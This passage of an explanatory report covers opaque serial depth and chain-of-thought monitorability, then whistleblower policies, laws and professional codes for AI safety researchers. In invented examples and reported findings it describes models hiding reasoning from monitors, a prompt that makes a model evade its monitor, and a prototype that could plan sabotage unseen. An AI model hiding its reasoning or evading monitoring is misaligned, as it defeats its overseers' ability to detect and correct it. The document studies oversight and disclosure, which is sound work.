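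A standard language model passes information through a stack of layers, writes a token (a word or part of one) and starts again, so long reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) defined and measured opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation that a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps.

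As a simplified example, suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer counts as one step. The model can take 100 steps before writing a token. If its designers send the information through the same layers ten times before each token, it can take 1,000 steps, and none of the additional steps appear in the text that a monitor reads.

OpenAI used a limited form of this looping in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that in some studies looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A competitor that learned how to do this could save a lot of money. Anthropic withholds architecture from METR because it considers the risk of a leak high, according to Hindustan Times. The worry is reasonable, since an evaluator could remember the main idea of a design without copying any files.

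OpenAI also gave a safety reason for caution about such news. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, who wrote after The Information reported on Astra's design that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If rivals believe that OpenAI gained an advantage by giving up readable reasoning, they may do the same. In Bostrom's terms, this is an idea hazard. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that others might go further than OpenAI, but he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications", which companies could hardly write without discussing their designs.

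Evaluators need to know about architecture because tests of a model's behaviour can miss too much. OpenAI's Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed a broad set of tests for whether a model's chain of thought reveals what it is doing. But monitorability tests cover only a few behaviours that researchers already know to look for, so relying on them alone would overestimate safety, as *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues. ("Neuralese" is reasoning in a model's internal numbers instead of words.)

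Architecture can also provide an earlier warning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version of the depth measure that people can calculate before training, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. Changing a design at that stage is much cheaper than repeating a training run.

Evaluators who knew only a model's computation depth might be falsely reassured, so they also need evidence about its monitorability. Pachocki said that the computation depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet Astra's system card reports a substantial decrease in monitorability. According to Understanding AI, one independent test also found that Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) blamed several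 developments other than depth: models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing anything down.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) offers a compromise in which companies would publish the approximate opaque depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and an outside evaluator would verify the figures. A company could express the depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. The evaluator would not have to see the secret design. It could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false figures to it.

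Redwood acknowledged that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but the amount seems small. If a company reported a multiple of 1.8, competitors could infer that it wasn't looping its layers dozens of times, but not how it had arranged them. OpenAI would find it hard to object to publishing such a figure, because Pachocki has already published one. The proposal would add a published method and an outside check. The interviews may be its weak point, since OpenAI employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outsiders could be reluctant to say much. Giving employees written permission to answer the evaluator's questions would help.

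### The case for openness

Research on opaque depth is a good example of what openness can achieve. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind released a tool that calculates upper limits on the opaque depth of any neural network. In June, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the measure to a model with an unusual, published design. It concluded that the model kept most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but warned that future designs might not. The November paper refined the measure and applied it to another Gemma model. If DeepMind had kept the method to itself, other developers would have had to invent their own, and outsiders could not have compared the results.

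*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argued that evaluators should eventually share much more about the AI agents they test, including transcripts, because a better understanding of such agents makes AI safer. The post noted that one evaluation report had left out transcripts and details of its agents.

Another argument is that the public bears much of the risk. If a company's AI agents break into a hospital's computers, the harm falls on patients who never agreed to the experiment. They have a claim to know about such dangers even if they can't fix them, because they can vote, press for regulation or refuse to use the product. This argument supports telling the public how likely and serious a danger is, but not publishing instructions for causing it.

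Openness also protects against reviewers who misuse a hazard rule. A reviewer who owns shares in the company may sincerely find a paper more dangerous when it would also hurt sales. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the danger or the sales decided the outcome. OpenAI, for example, hid the chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki wrote that the main purpose was to keep the reasoning free from pressure to look good, and that a secondary purpose was to stop rivals from training their models on it. This may well be true, but users would have seen the same product if the commercial reason had come first.

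### Separating safety from commercial motives

Wasil and colleagues proposed that each company set up a board to review publications for catastrophic risk. The board would include at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would skim most papers and fully review perhaps three to ten major decisions about papers and models. They could recommend publishing in full, in part or not at all. Such a board should be better than a public relations department at recognising that a paper about a dishonest model contains nothing dangerous.

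But the proposed board would not fully separate the two motives, because it would consider corporate interests as well as catastrophic risks. Each company could also decide whether to be bound by the board's recommendations. Wasil and colleagues worried that members might face retaliation for opposing a release that the company's leaders wanted. Members who approved a paper that embarrassed the company could also face retaliation.

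A stricter version would give safety reviewers and commercial reviewers separate powers. Suppose Ines, the researcher in the invented example, writes a paper on how her company's model hides part of its reasoning. The paper contains her finding, a prompt that reliably makes the model evade its monitor, and a description of the company's training method. The safety reviewers could remove the prompt until engineers had fixed the monitor. The commercial reviewers could hold back the training method for up to 90 days. Neither group could block the finding, and each would have to record a reason for every cut.

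Time-stamped records would help show what a company knew and when. Wasil and colleagues proposed that researchers write up a sensitive discovery immediately and store it in an encrypted private archive, with a statement of why they had withheld it. They would publish it once another team published something similar, or after a set period if they chose. In the seventeenth century, the scientist Robert Hooke similarly published his law of springs as an anagram to prove that he had discovered it first.

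This system suits a new technique, which another team may discover independently. It is less suitable for a fault in an unreleased model, because no other team can use the model to find it. A paper on such a fault would stay in the archive until the time limit expired. Even then, publication would be optional, and the researchers' confidentiality duty could still prevent it unless the company had agreed otherwise.

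A fixed limit on how long a company can delay publication matters most for the findings it would least like to release. Any single limit will sometimes be wrong, since 90 days may be too short to repair a serious flaw and too long for people already using a dangerous model. The company could ask for an extension, but someone without a stake in its sales should decide whether to grant it. An outside evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement could read the full paper and say publicly whether a longer delay would protect anyone besides the company.

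## What can a researcher report despite the employer's rules?

A researcher can often take a serious concern to a manager or a government agency even if a contract requires silence. Telling an outside evaluator or a journalist is much riskier. In their whistleblowing policies, most large developers set out how staff may report a concern and promise not to punish them for it. Statutes give stronger protection because they override contracts, but each covers only certain people, subjects and recipients of reports.

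### Company channels

In October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its policy on raising concerns. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) let staff and contractors go to a manager, human resources, the legal department or an anonymous hotline. OpenAI promised to protect them even if the concern proved unfounded, but it promised to investigate only misconduct. It referred complaints about its research plans and product launches to the teams responsible for those subjects, which could mean the people who had made the decision.

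OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) replaced this version in January 2026. Staff can now report any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The compliance team reviews the concern with experts and may send it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. The review is meant to check whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. A researcher who has already failed to persuade those people may therefore gain little from it.

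Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI company employees who want to raise concerns, described it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not published at the time.

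| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
| What they may report | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives the report | Managers, the compliance team or an anonymous hotline, among others | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer |
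| Retaliation barred | Any adverse action for raising a concern in good faith, including isolating someone or reducing their duties | Retaliation for raising a concern about the safety framework internally |

OpenAI's policy also lets staff report to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, without telling the company first. It does not count journalists or outside evaluators as authorities, and it lists media leaks as misconduct. The protection AIWI described in Anthropic's policy concerns reports made inside the company.

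OpenAI's policy lists the use of unapproved or alternative communication channels as misconduct. OpenAI therefore had a written rule against something like Tomek Korbak's use of Signal months before it dismissed him. This supports OpenAI's claim that clear policies existed. The three dismissed researchers maintain that managers had tolerated such messages, and the written rule doesn't show whether they had.

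Less is public about the other developers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found only fragments of a public whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind's staff are covered by Alphabet's general code of conduct, and Meta has a hotline and a code that refers to a whistleblowing policy. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had a policy but kept it private, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). None of the three had published a full policy by late January 2026. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said an AI company he did not name had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their policies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

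Employees may not be able to enforce a published policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company, but warned that such promises create no legal rights unless the company explicitly says so. American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. AIWI also found no way for an employee to appeal the outcome, and no clear evidence that the compliance team is independent of executives.

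Reporting internally also carries a risk of retaliation. AIWI cited figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, in which 95% of retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. By comparison, 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not: (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3. They describe different groups, so this is only a rough guide. Part of the difference is to be expected, because a company can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

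### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the statute to a superior, the attorney general, a federal authority, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. A report is protected even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it.

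The law also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and every quarter they must share the reports with their officers and directors, except those a report accuses. All frontier developers must notify covered employees of their rights. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not promise the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, although OpenAI may provide them anyway.

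Other employees have to rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects reports of suspected legal violations to a government agency or a superior. An engineer who builds data centres and learns that the company has lied in its safety framework could therefore report the lie. But neither law would protect the engineer for reporting a catastrophic danger that broke no rule, although a safety researcher who reported the same danger would be protected.

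### Britain's Employment Rights Act

The Employment Rights Act 1996 covers a much wider range of dangers. It protects a worker who discloses information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several problems, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic, and nobody has to have broken the law.

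Section 43J voids contract terms to the extent that they would prevent a protected disclosure, so Google DeepMind's lifetime clause could not stop Andreas Kirsch from making one. But it does not void the whole clause. It would not protect an essay that called Google's military contracts immoral without disclosing any information.

The conditions become stricter as the information travels further:

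- For a report to the employer, the worker needs only the reasonable belief described above.
- For a report to a regulator on an official list, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that regulator's remit.
- For a report to anyone else, such as a journalist, section 43G requires a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances.

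Section 43G also requires one of three conditions: the worker has already given substantially the same information to the employer or a listed regulator; the worker reasonably expects the employer to punish them for reporting to either; or no regulator is listed for the subject and the worker reasonably expects the employer to hide or destroy the evidence. Section 43H waives these conditions if the problem is exceptionally serious. A tribunal decides whether a disclosure was reasonable only after it has been made, so a worker can't be sure of protection when they call a newspaper.

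### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has extended this protection to reports of infringements of the Act itself. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it.

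The Directive protects more people than SB 53. OpenAI acknowledges in the European appendix to its policy that the Directive protects contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants, former employees, shareholders and volunteers.

According to that appendix, telling the media or a civil society organisation may be protected if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or the concealment of evidence. OpenAI's summary of the first condition is slightly too broad, because it suggests that an earlier report to the company alone may be enough. The Directive requires an earlier report to an authority, whether or not the person also reported to the company.

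### The securities rule and the complaint about OpenAI

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication, or threatening to, counts as impeding it. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. According to Transformer, the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) obtained a letter the whistleblowers had sent to the SEC's chair, and on 1 August he wrote to Sam Altman that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures. He was also concerned about the financial awards that the SEC pays to some whistleblowers.

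OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. But a policy can't fully make up for a contract that contradicts it, because an employee who reads both has to guess which one the company will follow. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*.

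The rule also has limited use for AI safety. A company does not violate securities law just by building a dangerous model, though it might by misleading investors about the danger. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the rule, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so it does not protect a researcher who tells only a manager.

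### Laws and bills of 2026

Two more states passed protections in 2026, and Connecticut's took effect on 1 October. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), frontier developers there may not dismiss, discipline or penalise an employee who works on catastrophic risks and has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The protection also covers whistleblowers as other Connecticut law defines them.

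Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July, effective 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Like SB 53, it requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this as an advance on California. The laws differ in who receives reports and how employees enforce their rights. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, added a state agency to the list of protected recipients but ruled out private lawsuits under the act, so an employee who suffered retaliation would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

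Congress has not yet passed a federal law protecting such reports. Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The last category would cover lawful conduct, and unlike SB 53 it sets no minimum number of deaths. The bill would protect reports to recipients including regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and managers, but not to the press.

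Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state laws. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, said it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If it also replaced those laws' protections for employees, researchers would need Grassley's bill much more than they do now.

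### An invented case: a lawful but dangerous design

Suppose Ines, the safety researcher in the earlier example, learns that her company's next model will have a heavily looped architecture, which lets it reason longer before it writes each word. No law forbids this design. She believes the model could plan sabotage without writing down anything that the company's monitors can read. The company's safety leaders read her analysis, conclude that their other safeguards are good enough, and approve the design.

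The table shows whether the law would protect her if she reported the danger. In the British row, she works in London, and in the European row, she works in Dublin.

| Law | Manager | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial catastrophic danger | Yes, on the same condition, if she goes to the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
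| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Yes, if she reasonably believes that someone's safety is likely to be endangered | Yes, if the subject is within a listed regulator's remit | Possibly, under section 43G or 43H | Possibly, under section 43G or 43H |
| EU Directive | Only if she reasonably believes that the design breaches EU law or defeats its purpose | Only on the same condition | Probably not, unless she meets the conditions for going public | Only if the design is a breach and she meets the conditions for going public |
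| US securities rule | No | Only the SEC, and only if she suspects a securities violation | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the company is mishandling a substantial and specific danger | Yes, on the same condition; also Congress | No | No |

In California, the company's disagreement would not defeat her claim, because the legal standard is whether she had reasonable cause for her concern. But she would have to connect the design to a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, such as a model evading its developer's control and killing more than 50 people in one incident. The company would call that connection speculative. A test in which a prototype got past the monitor would help her much more than a theoretical argument about hidden reasoning.

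If she went to a journalist, British law would give her the best chance of protection. She has already told her employer, which satisfies one of the three further conditions in section 43G. She would still need to show that going to the press was reasonable. A tribunal would probably be more sympathetic if she described the danger without detailing the architecture.

Under the EU Directive, her case depends on whether she thinks the design is lawful. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If she reasonably believes that the company has failed to do so, the Directive protects her report to the authorities even if a court later disagrees. If she accepts that the company has complied, she would have to make the harder argument that the design defeats the purpose of the rules.

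If Ines worked at OpenAI, the company would promise in its policy to protect her if she reported to a manager or a public authority. The compliance team might well find that the right people had made the decision and had her analysis when they made it. She would keep her job, at least in theory, and the company would build the model.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53's definition of a covered employee does not mention contractors. People at a security firm hired to attack a developer's model may therefore know as much about the danger as the developer's own staff but have less protection. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly, as Transformer noted. The EU Directive covers contractors, and British law covers many contractors and agency workers.

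Laws against retaliation mostly concern employment, so they don't clearly forbid a developer from punishing an outside evaluator by ending its access. Even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not help, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. The evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies, so a developer would not be its staff's employer under that definition.

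Company policies might fill part of the gap. AIWI thought Anthropic's policy seemed to let evaluators use its channel, but said the exact scope was unclear. OpenAI's policy covers "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", which may or may not include an evaluator that works in OpenAI's offices but isn't paid by the company. An access agreement that forbids the developer to end access because of a good-faith report would be more reliable than either policy.

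### Proving retaliation

A company rarely admits to firing someone for reporting a concern. It usually gives another reason, such as poor performance or a breach of policy, and it holds the records that would support or refute that reason. OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a researcher who gets a bad review after raising a concern may first have to show that the review was dishonest.

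SB 53 makes retaliation easier for an employee to prove. The employee must first show that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a company dismisses Ines for using an unapproved messaging app three weeks after she wrote to the attorney general. The company could probably meet that standard if it had dismissed everyone else it caught using the app, but probably not if dozens of colleagues had used it and kept their jobs.

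A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay reasonable legal fees. But the employee has to find a lawyer first and may lose, and a long dispute can cost a researcher much more than the fees. Someone who leaves before their equity vests may lose a large part of their expected pay. Grassley's bill would require reinstatement and double back pay for employees who win. Claimants would first have to go to the Department of Labor, and could generally go to court only if it had not decided within 180 days.

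Anonymous reporting avoids some of these problems, but it works poorly when few people know the secret. If only eight people have seen the design that Ines objects to, and she is the only one who argued against it, the company can guess who wrote to the attorney general.

### Trade secrets

Employers worry that staff will give away trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose such secrets. The worry is reasonable, because a report about a dangerous design may have to describe the design. But the companies have not opposed every such law, and Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

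California limits who receives the information. A covered employee may give trade secrets to the attorney general as part of a protected report, and the state's public records law does not apply to that report. The attorney general may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before doing so. From 2027 the attorney general will publish yearly anonymised figures on employees' reports, without trade secrets. Rivals and the public are therefore unlikely to learn much from a report unless an official leaks it.

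Federal trade secret law also protects employees and contractors who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Ines does not suspect a violation, so she would have to rely on SB 53. The EU Directive goes further than either American law, because it can protect even public disclosure of trade secrets if the person meets its conditions and reasonably believes the information is necessary to reveal a breach.

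A researcher can often avoid the conflict by reporting the danger without revealing the technique. Ines could tell the attorney general that a prototype got past its monitor in 12 of 40 tests, and that its written reasoning gave no warning in any of them, without explaining how the engineers arranged its layers. If the state wanted the design, it could ask the company.

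## How do professional codes compare?

Whistleblower laws protect some researchers who report a danger, but they usually don't require researchers to report it. Other professions sometimes do require disclosure. An American engineer must notify someone if an employer overrules a warning that lives are at risk, and a doctor who runs a clinical trial must publish the results even if the sponsor dislikes them. AI safety research has no generally accepted code, although two proposals since 2024 would supply parts of one.

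### When may or must an employee go public?

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test in a 1981 paper about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the test, which De George called a rule of thumb. An engineer is morally permitted to make safety information public if three conditions hold:

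1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The engineer has told their superiors about the concern.
3. If the immediate superiors gave no satisfactory answer, the engineer has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes a moral obligation only if two further conditions hold:

4. The engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the engineer is right and the company's policy is wrong.
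5. There is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains the reasoning behind the test. Many business ethicists think that employees owe their firm some loyalty, so disclosing its secrets needs a justification, which preventing serious harm can provide. But people don't have to make huge sacrifices for others, so employees don't have to ruin their careers to give a warning that will probably fail. Some philosophers reject the duty of loyalty because they see employment as simply an exchange of money for labour. Even if they are right, a researcher who signed a confidentiality agreement has made a promise and still needs a good reason to break it.

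The test is hard to apply to AI risks because De George wrote about harm that a product will do, whereas a safety researcher usually believes only that a model might do harm. The fourth condition is also difficult to meet, because the evidence is on the company's computers and copying it could get the researcher fired. A later version of the conditions, in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, is less strict. Whistleblowers can rely on evidence they can access but do not hold, and must take only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger and their own safety.

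Ines, who objected to her company's looped architecture in the earlier example, has told her manager and the company's safety leaders. Under De George's original conditions, she would also have to go to the board before she could go public. Her tests, in which a prototype got past its monitor 12 times out of 40, might convince an impartial observer. But she has little reason to think a newspaper article would stop the launch, so after going to the board she would be permitted, but not obliged, to go public.

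### Davis's criticism

The philosopher Michael Davis argued that De George's theory doesn't fit the people everyone regards as whistleblowers. De George expected whistleblowers to prevent harm and suffer only bearable consequences, but they often suffer terribly and prevent nothing. Some reveal a wrong when there is no harm left to prevent. Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. After the shuttle broke apart and killed its crew of seven, Boisjoly told a presidential commission what had happened.

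Davis proposed that the purpose of whistleblowing is to avoid complicity. On this view, employees must speak if they justifiably believe that their firm is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they reveal what they know.

Davis's account suits safety researchers unusually well, because a company can use their work to reassure the public. Suppose a researcher writes the section of a system card about monitoring, and the company deletes the passage about a test that the monitor failed. De George would not require the researcher to speak out if publicity would change nothing. Davis probably would, because the researcher's remaining text now helps to mislead readers.

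But complicity ends when the researcher resigns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Davis's theory covers only current insiders, and that many people find it counterintuitive to exclude Edward Snowden and the tobacco industry whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand. The theory would also let a researcher satisfy their conscience by leaving quietly without telling the public anything. Defenders of De George's theory reply that Davis misread both the theory and the famous cases. De George set out when going public is justified, and did not claim that every admired whistleblower meets the conditions. The two accounts can be combined more easily than the dispute suggests, because De George's first three conditions are a sensible test of when anyone may speak, and Davis gives a better reason why someone whose own name is on a misleading document may have to.

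### Engineering codes

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires less public speech than either philosopher does. An engineer whose judgement is overruled when life or property is in danger must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". For an unsafe building, that authority might be a city inspector. If an employer insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, the engineer must refuse to sign them, notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

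Speaking to the public is mostly optional for engineers. They "may express publicly technical opinions" if they know the facts and are competent in the subject. They may not reveal an employer's information without consent, except where the law or the code authorises or requires it. A separate clause also bans revealing business and technical secrets without consent but has no such exception, so an engineer who wants to warn the public has to decide which clause takes priority.

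The NSPE's rules on honesty could matter more to AI research than its rule on danger. Engineers must include all relevant information in their professional reports and must not make statements that omit a material fact. A researcher under the same rules could not sign a system card that left out a failed test, even if every sentence in it was true. The rules apply to engineers personally, wherever they work. California's SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it makes the company responsible for them.

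The duty to notify an authority is common in American engineering codes. NCEES's *U.S. Codes of Ethics handout 2019* (2019) sets the codes of different societies side by side, and several use almost the same words as NSPE's.

### A right without a duty: Case 82-5

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applies the code to cases that engineers submit. In Case 82-5, published as *Whistleblowing*, an engineer at a large defence company reviewed subcontractors' plans. The engineer told management that one subcontractor's work would cause excessive cost and delay, and urged it to demand a redesign. Management refused. After more memos and disagreement, management put a critical note in the engineer's file and then imposed three months' probation, with a warning of dismissal.

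The engineer asked whether he had an ethical duty or right to keep pressing the company or to report the matter to the authorities. NSPE's board answered that he had a right "as a matter of personal conscience" but no duty. The code requires engineers to withdraw and report only when public health, safety or welfare is in danger, and his complaint was about wasted public money. The board could have dismissed the case for that reason but thought that reading too narrow, because defence spending also affects public welfare.

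The right did not protect the engineer's job. The board acknowledged that whistleblowers may have to accept being fired for speaking out, even if they later win in court or in politics. In the earlier Case 65-12, it had likewise found that engineers could ethically refuse to work on a product they believed was unsafe, though they would probably lose their jobs.

Case 82-5 resembles many disputes at AI developers, in which a researcher thinks a decision is seriously mistaken but cannot show that it will injure anyone. NSPE would leave that researcher free to speak or stay silent. Its board has also expected engineers to try internal remedies first. In Case 97-12, it found that an engineer had broken the code by reporting an employer's apparent violation before pursuing the alternatives. The board later reviewed that ruling, partly out of concern over how people might read it.

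### Computing codes

Many AI researchers trained in computer science, so the codes of computing societies are closer to their work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) revised its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* in 2018. Under the code, computing professionals must report any signs of system risks that might result in harm. If leaders fail to act, "it may be necessary" to blow the whistle. ACM also warns that capricious or misguided reports can do harm.

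The first part is broader than the NSPE rule, because a member must report signs of risk even if nobody has overruled them or put a life in danger. The second part is much vaguer. "May be necessary" could mean a duty in some cases or only a permission, and ACM does not specify how long to wait for leaders to act. Under the code, members should also protect confidential information unless it is evidence of a violation of the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself, and even then they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities. The code therefore gives a researcher with confidential evidence of a danger more support for going to a regulator than to a journalist.

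The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is shorter and firmer. Members agree to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The code does not specify a recipient, so an employer could argue that telling a manager is enough, while a member could argue that the endangered public must be told. Members also promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation of the code. In principle, that promise binds managers who belong to IEEE as well as researchers.

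Neither society has much power over a developer. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who helped lead the revision of the ACM code, said that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, from 1992, but that "it didn't happen a lot". ACM now prefers to talk with people and companies about how to repair harm. Someone it expels can go on working in computing, and people who never joined have no membership to lose.

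### Medicine's duty to publish

Unlike engineers and computing professionals, doctors and scientists who experiment on people have a duty to publish their results. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, requires them to make even negative and inconclusive results public. Researchers are also accountable for how complete and accurate their reports are, and they must register a study in a public database before recruiting the first participant.

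The duty to publish trial results exists partly because participants accept risks to add to medical knowledge, and their sacrifice is wasted if the results are never published. Doctors may also keep prescribing a treatment that an unpublished trial has shown to be useless. This concern about misinformed decisions also applies to AI, because businesses and governments choose models partly based on published safety tests. The concern about participants' sacrifice applies less often because most safety tests involve no human subjects, although it could apply when a developer studies how a chatbot affects its users.

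A contract can prevent a researcher from fulfilling the duty, as the Synthroid case showed. Synthroid was the leading brand of levothyroxine, a hormone that people take for an underactive thyroid. In 1987 its manufacturer hired Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three cheaper versions. The company presumably expected Synthroid to do better. By the end of 1990, Dong's team had found that all four were equivalent.

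The contract forbade the researchers to publish without the company's written consent. Boots, which by then owned the product, spent years attacking the study's methods. *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, nevertheless accepted the paper after peer review and scheduled it for January 1995. Boots then invoked the contract. The university's lawyers warned the researchers that they might have to defend a lawsuit without the university's help, and Dong withdrew the paper. Company staff published their own analysis of the same data, which reached the opposite conclusion.

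*The Wall Street Journal* exposed the dispute in April 1996. The company relented, and *JAMA* published the study in April 1997. Dong's team estimated that replacing Synthroid with the cheaper versions could save American patients $356 million a year. At that rate, the 27-month delay in publication cost them up to $800 million, though many would not have switched.

The excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements with outside evaluators include a clause much like the one Dong signed, which requires written approval before publication. The Synthroid case suggests that peer review, a university post and a declared duty to publish offer little protection once a researcher has signed such a clause.

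In response to cases like this, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, announced in 2001 that its members would not consider studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. The committee now advises authors to avoid agreements that restrict their access to a study's data or their freedom to publish when and where they choose. Before signing anything, a researcher can tell a sponsor that a veto over publication would keep even a favourable result out of these journals.

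### How well the medical duty works

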